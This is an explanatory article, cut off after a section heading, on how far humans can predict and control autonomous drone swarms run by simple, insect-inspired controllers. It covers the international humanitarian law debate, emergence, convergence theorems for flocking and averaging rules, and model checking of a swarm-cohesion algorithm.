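# Predictability and Human Control of Autonomous Drone Swarms with Simple, Insect-Inspired Controllers

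## Swarms, simple controllers and the meaning of predictability

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with one another. Each aircraft carries a controller, the software that turns its sensor readings into actions. Some engineers write controllers as short sets of rules, often based on the behaviour of ants, bees and other insects. Others use learned controllers, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training or artificial evolution. Advocates of short rules argue that people can predict and check them more easily than a trained network.

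The complaint against learned control has an engineering basis. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes in the input to a deep neural network may produce chaotic changes in its output, and engineers typically have no formal theory that guarantees its behaviour and no way to test every condition. Such a network is often a "black box", meaning that people know its inputs and outputs but cannot see how it gets from one to the other. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) adds that nobody can be completely confident how an opaque system will behave in a particular deployment. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, the robotics professor and former US Navy pilot Cummings (2026) writes that rule-based software accounts for the vast majority of the AI in weapon systems, although militaries are working to add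 neural networks.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A drone swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because the drones may coordinate their flight while a person picks every target. If it is one, its predictability matters legally. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive, and to take precautions, which they cannot do without some idea of what the weapon will do. States have discussed this problem since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, and later in its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Many of them want a standard of "meaningful human control", under which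 people keep real, informed control over the use of force. They disagree about what this standard requires, and drafts of the text negotiated in Geneva instead use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### What counts as a swarm

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), define swarms as multi-robot systems whose members coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Some of the experts they cite accept a swarm of two and others require at least forty, but size alone does not make a group a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli do not count Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics as a swarm, although it had 1,218 drones in the air, because an external computer commanded each drone and none made its own decisions. Many armed drones launched together without coordination are likewise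 a salvo rather than a swarm.

In a pre-planned show or a salvo, each machine's path depends on its own instructions and the air around it, so an analyst can predict each path separately. In a swarm, each machine also responds to the others. An onlooker may not be able to tell a swarm from the other kinds of group because, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note, the difference lies in algorithms that the onlooker cannot see.

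Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, define a swarm more strictly. They require several similar agents, a recognisable group behaviour, sensing and action by each agent, local interaction, and no leader or outside control. This definition includes a flock of starlings but excludes a drone show. It also excludes a mixed group of aircraft and ground vehicles, which they would count as several swarms. That exclusion is awkward for military purposes, since the US research agency DARPA has planned such mixed groups for fighting in cities. UNIDIR's broader definition fits the machines that armed forces want to build.

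### Where "minimal cognition" comes from

A minimal-cognition controller has few internal states and little or no memory, planning or model of the world. The phrase describes a style of control. It is not a legal term or the name of an established category of weapon. It comes from cognitive science, where researchers asked how little machinery an organism or robot needs for its behaviour to look intelligent.

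In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary toy vehicles with sensors wired more or less directly to their motors. A reader who saw only a vehicle's movement might have credited it with fear or affection. From the mid-1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built similar real machines by stacking simple behaviours in layers. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander, and no central planner held a map of the room. In the 1990s Randall Beer studied what he called minimally cognitive behaviour in simulated agents, whose tasks included telling one falling shape from another. Artificial evolution had set the connections in the small neural networks that controlled Beer's agents, so one of the research programmes that gave minimal cognition its name used learned controllers.

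Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, tried to identify the lower limit of cognition. They thought insects, a common choice among roboticists, were a rather arbitrary starting point, and used the bacterium *Escherichia coli* instead. They argued that minimal cognition needs a mechanism that couples sensing to movement, in a body that continually produces and maintains itself. No drone has such a body, so even the simplest falls outside their definition. Engineers who apply the term to robots use only the part about sensing and movement.

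Van Duijn and colleagues also object to treating lower organisms as bundles of fixed reflexes. They write that researchers who examine supposedly mindless behaviours closely find the processes behind them very complex and extraordinarily hard to reproduce in robots. A simple animal therefore does not imply a simple mechanism, and software is not necessarily simple because the idea for it came from an insect.

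### One task, three controllers

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to reach a lamp in a dark room. It has a light sensor on each side of its front and a motor for each wheel.

A reactive rule makes the robot's action depend on its present sensor readings and nothing else. One of Braitenberg's designs crosses the wires, so that each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side:

- left wheel speed = *b* + *k* × right sensor reading
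- right wheel speed = *b* + *k* × left sensor reading

Here *b* is a basic speed and *k* is a positive number that sets how strongly light affects the motors. If the lamp is to the left, the left sensor gives the higher reading, so the right wheel turns faster and the robot turns left, towards the lamp. When the readings are equal, it drives straight. Anyone who knows *b* and *k* can calculate the response to any pair of readings by hand.

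A finite-state machine adds a short list of states and conditions for switching between them, so the same reading can lead to different actions in different states. *E. coli* offers a model with two states. In the "run" state, as van Duijn and colleagues describe it, the bacterium's flagella turn together and drive it forward for up to a few seconds. In the "tumble" state they turn the other way for about a tenth of a second and leave the cell pointing in a new, random direction, on average 60 degrees from the old one. The cell compares the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a moment ago. It tumbles less often when an attractant is increasing and more often when it is decreasing. A robot could look for the lamp in the same way with a single light sensor, two states and a stored copy of the previous reading. Its path would wander but drift towards the light.

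In the smallest neural-network controller for this robot, each wheel speed is a weighted sum of the two sensor readings plus a constant, which makes six numbers in all, four weights and two constants. A program chooses these numbers instead of the engineer. It tries random values in simulation, scores each set by how close the robot comes to the lamp, keeps the best sets, alters them slightly and repeats. With a middle layer of ten artificial neurons the network has 52 numbers, and networks that recognise objects in images commonly have millions. The robot may behave differently on a real floor than in simulation. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap, and it affects hand-written rules too.

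Suppose training produces the crossed wiring, with *k* for the two crossed weights, zero for the other two, and *b* for both constants. The learned controller is then identical to the hand-written one. How simple a controller is doesn't depend on whether it was learned or written by hand, though arguments for insect-inspired control often conflate the two. The six-number network is tiny even though it is learned. A flight-control program with thousands of hand-written conditions is not simple, and there may be no single engineer who understands all of it.

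A controller's size mostly determines whether a person can work through it. Its origin also matters, because a programmer can usually explain what each rule is for, whereas training provides only a score on the cases it covered. A weapon may contain both hand-written and learned software, in which case "simple controller" may describe only the part that flies it. Cummings calls AI-enabled computer vision a cornerstone of lethal autonomous weapons, so a drone could keep its place in a swarm by following three hand-written rules and still depend on a large learned network to pick out a vehicle.

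### The case for copying insects

Guido de Croon, Julien Dupeyroux, Sawyer Fuller and James Marshall make the case for modelling robot AI on insects in *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots*, a TU Delft review published in *Science Robotics* in June 2022. They write that small robots have to work for long periods in unknown and changing places, which insects already do with minimal yet robust solutions. A honeybee has about a million neurons. Deep learning, by contrast, is loosely inspired by the primate visual cortex, and they think its success has led engineers to treat every problem of autonomy as a problem of perception.

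The reviewers attribute the efficiency of insects to three things, which the University of Sheffield also describes in its account of the paper. First, an insect's body has well-placed sensors and suitable limbs, which reduce or eliminate the computation its brain has to do. Second, an insect can move in ways that make sensing easier. Third, its hardware suits the kind of computation it carries out. A colony of social insects can also perform tasks that no member could do alone. The reviewers' own robots include a swarm of tiny drones that locates gas leaks and a walking robot that navigates by the polarisation of skylight.

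These are arguments for efficiency and robustness. They lend some indirect support to the claim about predictability, since an analyst has less to examine in a controller that fits on a very small chip. But the argument from the body also counts against that claim. If the machine's shape and its contact with the world help determine its behaviour, a person who has read every line of the code still has to study the body and the surroundings.

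The stronger claims come from Opteran, a Sheffield spin-out that turns findings about insect brains into software for robots. Marshall is its co-founder and chief scientific officer. The University of Sheffield's *Bees are helping design the next generation of autonomous technology* objects to deep learning because nobody can know exactly what a network has learnt or, more importantly, what it has not. In the abstract of its talk at the 2022 Embedded Vision Summit, Opteran called deep learning "fragile and opaque" and promised "explainable autonomy" from reverse-engineered brain circuits. The product description in Opteran's *Billions of years of evolution* lists "verifiable algorithms" as a benefit, but the entry does not specify which property can be verified or how.

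A vendor's claims of this kind need the same kind of evidence, such as a proof of a stated property. Opteran's chief executive, David Rajan, offered an anecdote about robustness in Tech.eu's *The third wave of AI is here*. Managers at SAFELOG, a German maker of warehouse robots, picked a robot up and put it down elsewhere, and it worked out its new position within a second. They also shone torches into its cameras without stopping it. That is a good sign for a warehouse robot, and Rajan described warehouses, industrial inspection and cars as the company's markets. But the anecdote doesn't show whether anyone could prove a property of the software or foresee what a few hundred such machines would do together.

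Opteran's algorithms are also hard to classify as either written or learned. The company advertises them as free of training, and its engineers write them, but the algorithms copy circuits that evolved in insects. An engineer can copy a circuit faithfully without knowing every condition under which it fails.

### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole group that arises from interactions between its members and is not written into any member's program. Vega and Nowzari give a simple example. Each robot has no memory and moves forward at constant speed. Its sensor outputs one if another robot is within a cone in front of it and zero if not. The robot turns as sharply as it can in one direction when the output is one, and in the other direction when it is zero. Under suitable conditions the robots end up travelling around a shared circle, a pattern called milling, even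 though none of them is programmed with a shared circle or a common centre. In a more complicated simulation from random starting positions, the pattern took about 100 seconds to appear.

Philosophers and complexity scientists grade emergence by how the parts relate to the whole. In nominal emergence the connection is plain, as in a clock, and Vega and Nowzari reserve the term for systems whose parts do not respond to one another. Weak emergence involves feedback between the parts, as in a flock of starlings or a robot swarm. The group's behaviour still follows from the parts, but it is hard to trace how, and some researchers hold that the only way to learn the outcome is to run a simulation. Strong emergence would be a property that nobody could reduce to the parts, and consciousness is the usual candidate.

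Vega and Nowzari's main thesis is that these classifications depend on the observer. They imagine six dots moving evenly around a circle. The dots could be points on one rigid turntable, separate objects pushed round by an outside force, robots with the two-output sensor, or more elaborate robots that measure their distance from a centre and from their neighbours to form a ring. The visible paths are identical in all four cases. Earlier researchers had argued that the classification depends only on how finely observers look and how much of the scene they take in. Vega and Nowzari add what observers know about the system's inner workings, and conclude that two people watching the same system at the same time can disagree about whether anything has emerged.

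Others reject this and hold that whether a group property is new in kind compared with the properties of the parts does not depend on what anyone knows or finds surprising. Vega and Nowzari's own formal definitions partly support these critics, because the definitions are based on whether each robot's motion depends on the other robots. That is a fact about the robots, though observers differ in whether they know it. On either view, a designer with the source code and a soldier with a screen are in different positions to foresee what the same swarm will do. The soldier may watch a hundred successful demonstrations without learning which mechanism produced them or how it will respond in new conditions.

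Engineers cannot simply design out emergence, because they want swarms that adapt to unfamiliar surroundings but also remain controllable and predictable. Vega and Nowzari suggest that a system without weak emergence would be inflexible. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how individual rules relate to the desired behaviour of the group.

A later UNIDIR survey supports part of the case for simple rules over learned control. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) warn that hidden interactions, including those within a swarm, can create feedback loops and other unintended effects, and that these may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning. They also report a common belief that code which designers can inspect and alter is a robust safeguard. They add that it is not yet clear how far such code prevents hidden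 interactions in highly autonomous systems, especially where the software optimises itself.

### What it means to predict a swarm

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, published by UNIDIR in September 2020, is the most direct treatment of the term "predictability". UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), noted that diplomats and engineers had been using "predictable" and "understandable" with considerable ambiguity. According to UNIDIR (2021), a military AI system should do what people expect, and do so for intelligible reasons.

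Predictability is the degree to which people can foresee what a system will do. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, treats it as the probability that a system will behave as anticipated within the limits of the task it was designed for. Drawing on Holland Michel's study, Spazian and colleagues say that predictability varies with the surroundings and with how well the people involved understand the machine.

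Cummings offers a tighter definition, on which a completely predictable system always gives the same output for the same input. This is determinism, which is neither enough for useful prediction nor necessary for it. The lamp-seeking robot with crossed wires is deterministic, but nobody can say where it will go without knowing where the lamps are. In a swarm, each machine's input also includes the movements of all its neighbours. Cummings's own example of randomness is a robot vacuum cleaner that changes direction without apparent logic and still covers every inch of the floor. People can predict that it will clean the whole floor without being able to predict its next turn.

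Predictability is often confused with reliability, effectiveness and resistance to exploitation. Reliability is the extent to which a system works without failing, and *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out that a failure can itself be predictable. Van Duijn and colleagues retell an old anecdote about a digger wasp that an experimenter trapped in endless repetition of one inborn routine. The wasp was perfectly predictable but accomplished nothing. In war, an enemy could manipulate a swarm in the same way, because an opponent may learn to exploit a rule whose effects its designers can foresee.

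Explainability means that people can give an intelligible account of why a system acted as it did. It differs from predictability, because investigators can often explain a crash that no one foresaw. Verification means showing that a system has a stated property, by mathematical proof or by checking every possible case, whereas testing only samples cases. The verified property may be narrow. For example, a proof that no two drones ever come within a metre of each other does not establish where the swarm will fly.

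For a swarm there is also the matter of what exactly people are trying to foresee, and here three levels need separating:

- **the single machine:** what one drone will do, given its readings and its state
- **the group:** what pattern or collective action the drones will produce together
- **the effects:** what will follow in the world, including who or what comes to harm

Being able to predict behaviour at one level does not guarantee being able to predict it at the next. The two-output sensor rule is easy to follow for a single robot, but few readers would guess the shared circle from it. The difficulty is reversed for *E. coli*, since no one can predict the path of one cell, but a large population in a chemical gradient will drift towards the attractant. Simple control most directly helps people predict a single machine. How much it helps with a group depends on the rule, the number of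 machines and the conditions in which they operate. Those conditions may include another swarm, and *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* records the concern that interactions between swarms raise the risk of unpredictable events and of escalation.

A swarm's effects also depend on factors outside its controllers. A working paper submitted to the CCW GGE (2019) states that all autonomous weapon systems will always be unpredictable to some degree because they interact with their environment. Commanders can reduce this unpredictability to some extent by restricting the task, area and time of operation. Self-driving cars show how much uncertainty the environment can add. In the 2023 California crash data that Cummings analysed, half of the crashes followed possible false detections by the car, and another third followed unexpected actions by other people. Designers had anticipated neither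 category. Those cars use neural networks, so the figures cannot show whether hand-written rules would have recognised obstacles better. However, a car with any kind of controller would still face unexpected actions by other people.

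## What mathematics says about groups that follow simple rules

Anyone who knows every member's rule, the starting positions and all outside influences can work out what a group will do by applying the rules one step at a time. Mathematicians look for conclusions that hold for every starting position and make this step-by-step work unnecessary. They have found such conclusions for some simple rules and have proved that for others no general method exists.

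### Three agents on a line

Suppose three agents stand on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2. At each step, every agent moves to the average position of all agents within distance 1, including itself. At the first step, the left agent averages 0 and 1 and moves to 0.5. The middle agent averages all three positions and stays at 1, and the right agent moves to 1.5. All three are now within distance 1 of one another, so at the second step they all move to 1 and stay there.

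If the third agent starts at 2.01 instead of 2, it is 1.01 from the middle agent, so neither counts the other. The first two agents meet at 0.5 and the third stays at 2.01, so the group splits permanently, with a gap of 1.51. If distance 1 is a metre, a one-centimetre difference in starting position changes the outcome, although nothing in the rule is random.

The result is this sensitive only near a threshold. If the third agent starts at 1.9 or 1.99, the three still meet, at about 0.97 and 0.997 respectively. An analyst who can measure positions to the nearest centimetre can therefore predict the result from most starting points, but not from those near the threshold. In a large group, many pairs may be near a threshold.

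The rule is the Hegselmann-Krause model, which was devised to study how people influence one another's opinions. Wedin and Hegarty (2014) explain in *A quadratic lower bound for the convergence rate* that the agents always stop after a finite number of steps, with any two either in the same place or more than distance 1 apart. They proved that *n* agents starting from the slowest positions take at least on the order of *n*² steps. The best proven upper limit is on the order of *n*³ steps, and the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) still gives the same two limits.

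The slow cases look ordinary. A chain of 301 agents spaced exactly 1 apart stops after about 250 steps. Wedin and Hegarty's estimate, based partly on simulations, implies that the same number of agents would take about 2,500 steps if 101 formed the chain and 100 more crowded together a hundredth of a unit beyond each end.

Small changes to the model weaken these guarantees. An agent on a line that loses contact with all the others never regains it, but on a flat surface it may, because two agents can move to a point within reach of a third that neither could detect before. *On the Convergence Properties of Social Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics* (2019) examines a version in which a network limits which agents have access to each other's positions. Under some conditions, two groups then take arbitrarily long to merge, so the number of agents no longer determines a maximum time.

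### How long a flock takes to settle

Flying machines usually coordinate their velocities as well as their positions. *The Convergence of Bird Flocking* (Chazelle, 2009) analyses a standard model in which each bird repeatedly changes its velocity to a weighted average of its own and those of all birds within distance 1. Birds within that distance are linked, and a flock is a set of birds connected by these links, directly or through other birds. Earlier researchers had proved that such groups settle under various conditions, but Chazelle knew of no limit on how long they take.

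Chazelle proved that in a group of *n* birds, flocks stop breaking up and each bird's direction is essentially fixed after at most *n*^O(*n*³) steps. The exponent includes an unknown constant that multiplies *n*³. If that constant were 1, the upper bound for ten birds would be 10^1000 steps.

The second is how long the network of neighbours takes to stop changing, which is far longer. Chazelle expresses it with a "tower of twos", where each number is 2 raised to the power of the previous one: 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then 2^65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits. In the worst case, *n* birds need more steps than a tower of height log(*n*/2), with logarithms to base 2, but never more than a tower of height 4 log *n*. The proof assumes that *n* is large, but the lower formula already gives the number with almost 20,000 digits when *n* is 64.

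Flocks can take a very long time to meet because they can end up flying almost parallel to one another. When two flocks meet, they average their velocities, and the merged flock may approach the next one at a tiny angle. After *t* steps this angle can be exponentially small in *t*, so the wait for the next meeting can be exponentially long. In Chazelle's worst case, *n* birds merge into flocks of two, then four, then eight, and so on. This takes only about log *n* rounds, but each wait is exponentially longer than the last. The birds start in a simple row with three different velocities, although Chazelle also allows a few small disturbances to simplify the proof.

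Chazelle writes that the bounds "obviously say nothing about physical birds in the real world". They are also of little use for predicting drones with an hour's battery life. The operator needs to know what the swarm will do in that hour, and a guarantee about its eventual state may apply only after the batteries have run out.

Later work gives better bounds under extra conditions. Chazelle and Karntikoon (2022), in *Quick Relaxation in Collective Motion*, let two birds form a new link only if their velocities differ by a minimum amount, which excludes nearly parallel meetings. The time to settle is then polynomial in the number of birds if the number of flocks stays below a fixed limit. This bound can still be very loose. For a single flock of 100 birds in which each gives its neighbours a weight of one hundredth, the main term is about 10^18 steps before any constants.

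Chazelle and Karntikoon (2024), in *The s-Energy and Its Applications*, showed that the time averaging systems in general take to come within a distance ε of their final state has the form *C*(log 1/ε)^*m*, where *C* depends on the network and *m* is the largest number of disconnected groups at any moment. If ε is a thousandth, the base-2 logarithm is about 10, so (log 1/ε)^*m* is about 10 for one connected group and 100,000 for five. Keeping a swarm connected therefore gives designers a much stronger guarantee of how quickly it will settle, but an enemy can remove that guarantee by jamming the swarm's links.

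### Chaos, undecidability and simulation

In all the rules so far, if one agent responds to another, the second also responds to the first. In *The Dynamics of Influence Systems* (2012), Chazelle drops this condition and lets each agent choose its neighbours by its own criterion. For example, a cricket might follow the five closest ants in its field of view, while a spider follows ladybirds within two feet. Each agent still only moves towards the average position of those it has chosen.

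A system of only four agents can be chaotic. In Chazelle's example, forecasting one agent's position *t* steps ahead requires knowing the starting positions to on the order of *t* binary digits. Measurements accurate to one part in a million provide 20 binary digits, which would allow a forecast of roughly 20 steps. With nine agents, such a system can simulate any computer program. Predicting its basic properties is then undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

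Chazelle also proved that this complexity is extremely fragile. After a single tiny random shift, made at the start, in the thresholds at which agents change neighbours, the system almost surely settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. The cycle may be exponentially long, so an observer might never recognise the repetition. The proof also needs a rule that stops microscopic differences between agents from changing their links.

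Undecidability is harder to avoid in cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update together according to their neighbours' states. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (Guillon and Richard, 2010) considers infinite rows of two-state cells and a rule's limit set, the patterns that can still appear arbitrarily late. Apart from trivial properties, which hold for every rule or for none, the only property of the limit set that an algorithm can determine is whether it contains every possible pattern. *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) extends undecidability to the patterns that remain after typical starts, in a technical sense of "typical", so ignoring exceptional starts does not remove the problem.

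The philosopher Mark Bedau used this kind of difficulty to define weak emergence precisely. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls a property of a whole system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the parts' rules and the external conditions, but only by simulation. His main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are.

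In the Game of Life, a starting pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino grows irregularly and produces smaller moving patterns called gliders. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and as far as Bedau knew, the only way to find this out was to run the game. Because the Game of Life can imitate any computer, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise.

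Bedau's later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* contrasts simulation with "short-cut" derivations, such as a formula that gives the state at any future time. Both methods work for the three agents on the line. A proof shows that they will end up in separate clusters more than distance 1 apart, whatever their starting positions. Finding out which clusters would normally require running the rule, which takes little time because the number of steps has a modest upper bound.

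Some philosophers object that weak emergence only describes the limits of our knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports this objection and tries to answer it. Bedau holds that weak emergence depends on whether a short cut exists, not on whether anyone has found one. People rarely know whether one exists, and new proofs keep appearing. For *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (2026), the researchers had proved a limit on the expected finishing time of one variant of the averaging rule. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol extended this to a limit on the worst case and proved a worst-case limit for another variant.

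Weakly emergent behaviour can be predicted statistically. Bedau points out that one can run the Game of Life from many random starts, measure how often a glider soon appears, and state the result as a probability. Engineers can do the same for a swarm. But the reality gap applies here too, because a simulation of a weapon needs the weather, the terrain and the enemy's reactions as input.

### Energy functions

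Many proofs that a group will settle use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number, like an energy, to each arrangement of the group. If every step lowers this number until the group stops, the group can never return to an earlier arrangement. If the number also has a minimum and each step lowers it by at least a fixed amount, the proof also limits how long the group can take to settle.

For the averaging rule, one such function adds up the squared distances between all pairs of agents, counting any distance above 1 as 1:

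| Starting positions | Energy at start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2.01 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases the energy falls until the agents stop. In the second case it stops falling at 2, because the isolated agent is more than distance 1 from each of the other two. We can use the function to prove that both groups will settle, but we can't tell from the starting value of 3 which will split. *On Convergence Rate of Scalar Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics* (2012) uses a Lyapunov function to put an upper bound on how long agents following this rule can take to settle.

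Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, by choosing a set of safe states and building a controller that provably keeps the swarm within it. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (Harwell and Gini, 2020) cites work that does this with Lyapunov functions for problems such as patrolling an area. Harwell and Gini add that a controller with many guarantees may perform worse than one tuned by trial and error, and they think either may be the better choice, depending on the application. The case for a guarantee is stronger for a weapon than for a warehouse robot, as long as the guaranteed property matters, such as that no drone leaves a given area.

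Energy functions are sometimes hard to find. Chazelle notes that for flocking models like his with eight or more birds, researchers have proved that no suitable quadratic function exists. His alternative, the *s*-energy, is a sum over all steps in the group's history. Each step contributes the sum of the lengths, each raised to the power *s*, of the separate stretches of line that the links between agents cover. For example, if the links cover the stretches from 1 to 4 and from 5 to 9, that step contributes 3^*s* + 4^*s*.

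*A Sharp Bound on the s-Energy and Its Applications to Averaging Systems* (Chazelle, 2018) proves a sharp limit on the total. Because the total is finite, long links can occur only a limited number of times. The proof makes few assumptions about the group. For example, an opponent could repeatedly pick any two agents at least ε apart and move them anywhere between their old positions, except too close to either end. The process must still end, whatever the opponent chooses, and the paper gives the maximum number of steps.

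### Rate equations for large groups

Rate equations predict how many members of a group will be doing something, without following any of them individually. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, show how to write them directly from a single robot's controller. Suppose that each robot is either searching for objects or carrying one home. Every second, a searching robot has a 2% chance of finding an object and a carrying robot has a 3% chance of finishing its delivery. If *S* is the fraction of robots that are searching, then

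d*S*/d*t* = 0.03(1 − *S*) − 0.02*S*

The two flows balance when *S* is 0.6. If the robots act independently, a group of 2,000 will have about 1,200 searching at any moment, typically give or take 22. A group of 20 will have about 12, give or take two, a much larger error in proportion. Nobody can say which robots will be searching, but the proportion searching becomes more predictable as the group grows.

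The method can work for fairly small groups. Lerman and colleagues cite a study of how ants divide up tasks, in which the average equations agreed with an exact random model for as few as ten ants. Another study found that they agreed with simulations of 16 to 24 robots. *Mean Field Behaviour of Collaborative Multi-Agent Foragers* (2021) derives convergence guarantees for the large-group limit of a swarm that leaves trails as an ant colony does.

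The equations have to include the right details of the controller to match a swarm's behaviour closely. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) modelled robots choosing collectively between two options. Basic rate equations reproduced the swarm's behaviour only qualitatively, but equations that also included the robots' alternation between exploring and broadcasting their opinions agreed closely with simulations.

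An average may also not match any individual run. If a swarm always ends up unanimous but picks option A in half of its runs, the average is 50% support for each option, which no finished run shows. Lerman and colleagues warn that their models describe the average of many experiments, and that a system can stray far from it when its members' behaviour is strongly correlated. Members of a swarm influence one another by design, so engineers have to check for each rule whether runs stay close to the average.

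### When the assumptions fail

Rate equations of this kind assume that a robot's next state depends only on its present one. The simplest also assume good mixing, meaning that each robot meets others in proportion to their numbers in the whole group. This assumption fails when robots crowd at a doorway. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* extends the equations to groups whose make-up varies from place to place, but the mathematics is more complicated. *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments* (2020), funded by the US Navy, makes a different simplification in its analysis of the swarm's average motion, assuming that the forces that keep neighbours from colliding cancel out.

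Convergence proofs usually assume accurate sensing. In the example that starts at 0, 1 and 2, if the middle agent fails to detect the right one at the first step, the agents move to 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Despite the error, they all meet at about 0.83 at the next step. If the middle and right agents both fail to detect each other, however, the group splits permanently. Two drones in the same patch of smoke could easily fail in this way. Chazelle's flocking proof also assumes that links are mutual, so it does not cover a drone that follows others with a forward-facing camera while they cannot detect it. Physical robots also fail in ways that the equations leave out.

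An adversary can cause harm even when every theorem holds. Suppose three agents have gathered at position 1 and an enemy places a decoy at position 2 that looks like a fourth agent but stays still. At each step the three agents cover a quarter of the remaining distance, so they converge on the decoy. If the decoy then moves away slowly enough to stay in range, they will follow it. Chazelle and Karntikoon's results cover groups with stubborn members, which never move, and give an upper bound on how long the attraction takes.

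### Applying the theorems to a particular swarm

A worst-case theorem shows what can happen from some starting position, but not how often it happens or whether a given swarm will ever be in that position. Undecidability means that no single algorithm can answer a question for every rule in a class, though the answer for one particular rule may be easy to prove. It does not apply to a finite number of digital machines in a finite digital simulation, because an analyst could in principle check every combination of states. However, the number of combinations is the main obstacle to model checking, the automated search of all of a system's states. Twenty machines with ten states each have 10^20 combinations, before counting positions.

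Upper limits and convergence proofs apply to an individual swarm, provided its sensors, links and surroundings meet their assumptions. They cover the group's motion but not its effects.

The negative results hold for learned controllers as well as for short rules written by hand. A common type of neural network calculates a piecewise-linear function, one made of straight or flat pieces. Chazelle notes that systems that repeatedly apply such functions can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can answer every question about their long-term behaviour.

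The positive results do not depend on how a controller was made either. Chazelle's theorem on averaging systems covers any controller that always moves an agent to a point between its neighbours, not too close to the outermost ones, as long as the links are mutual. An engineer can see from the averaging rule that it has this property, but would have to prove that a trained network has it for every possible input before applying the theorem.

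## Proving properties of simple swarm controllers

In model checking, a program searches every possible behaviour of a design for one that breaks a stated requirement. It checks one controller at a time, usually with a fixed number of robots, whereas the theorems on averaging and flocking cover whole classes of rules. The method suits short hand-written controllers because engineers often already write them as finite-state machines.

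In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) tried temporal verification on swarms because each robot in a swarm is much simpler than a large single robot, and because ordinary tests reveal little about how the group behaves.

### How a model checker works

Dixon and colleagues studied the "alpha" algorithm, which Nembrini had developed to keep a group of robots together using radio. Each robot drives forward and regularly sends a signal to check which others are in range. If the number of replies falls below a threshold, called alpha, the robot makes a U-turn. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction, which stops the group from collapsing in on itself.

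The check has four steps:

1. **Describe the robot as a finite-state machine.** The robots move one square at a time on a 5 × 5 grid. A robot that leaves at the top re-enters at the bottom, and likewise at the sides. Its state consists of its square, one of four directions and one of two modes, "forward" or "coherence" (trying to rejoin the group), which makes 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states. It can detect robots in the eight squares around it, and alpha is 1, so one neighbour is enough.
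2. **State the property in temporal logic**, a notation for claims about time. The property here is G F *connected* for every robot. G means "at every moment" and F means "at that moment or a later one", so a robot may lose contact but must always regain it eventually.
3. **Search every reachable state.** The program starts from all permitted arrangements of the robots, works out which arrangements can follow, and continues until it finds no new ones. The number of arrangements is finite, so if the property can fail, there is a loop in which some robot never has a neighbour.
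4. **Return the result.** If there is no such loop, the property holds in every run of the model. If there is one, the program prints the steps that lead into it, which are called a counterexample.

A safety property, such as "no robot ever enters this square", is easier to check because the program only has to search for a single bad state.

### Two robots pass and three fail

With two robots that moved simultaneously, the property held on every grid Dixon and colleagues tried, and each check took less than a second. With three robots, it failed every time. In one counterexample, robots 1 and 2 travel north in single file, while robot 3 starts beside robot 1 and heads south. Robot 3 loses contact after one step, turns round and follows the others. They do not wait, because each still has a neighbour, and all three robots move at the same speed, so robot 3 stays two squares behind robot 1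 forever.

Increasing the radio range to two squares, or alpha to 2, did not remove the problem. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failures in a separate simulation. The counterexample above does not depend on the grid's wrap-around edges, and they proved that a similar one exists on every larger grid. Nembrini already knew that the rule, which takes four sentences to describe, could fail when a single link joins a robot or subgroup to the rest of the swarm, and had designed an improved "beta" algorithm.

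The result for two robots depended on how the model represented time. If the robots took turns, or if one could move many times before the other, even two robots could lose each other permanently. Dixon and colleagues had expected variable timing to be the most realistic, because real robots share no clock. They chose simultaneous movement because their robots move at almost the same speed and check their links several times per step. This reasoning is sound enough for laboratory robots, but the guarantee depends on it.

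The property also does not guarantee that a swarm of four or more robots stays together. Dixon and colleagues point out that four robots could split into two pairs that never meet again and still satisfy it, because every robot would have a neighbour. This did not affect their checks of two and three robots, but an engineer who reused the formula for a larger swarm could obtain a valid proof for a swarm that splits up.

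### State explosion and counting

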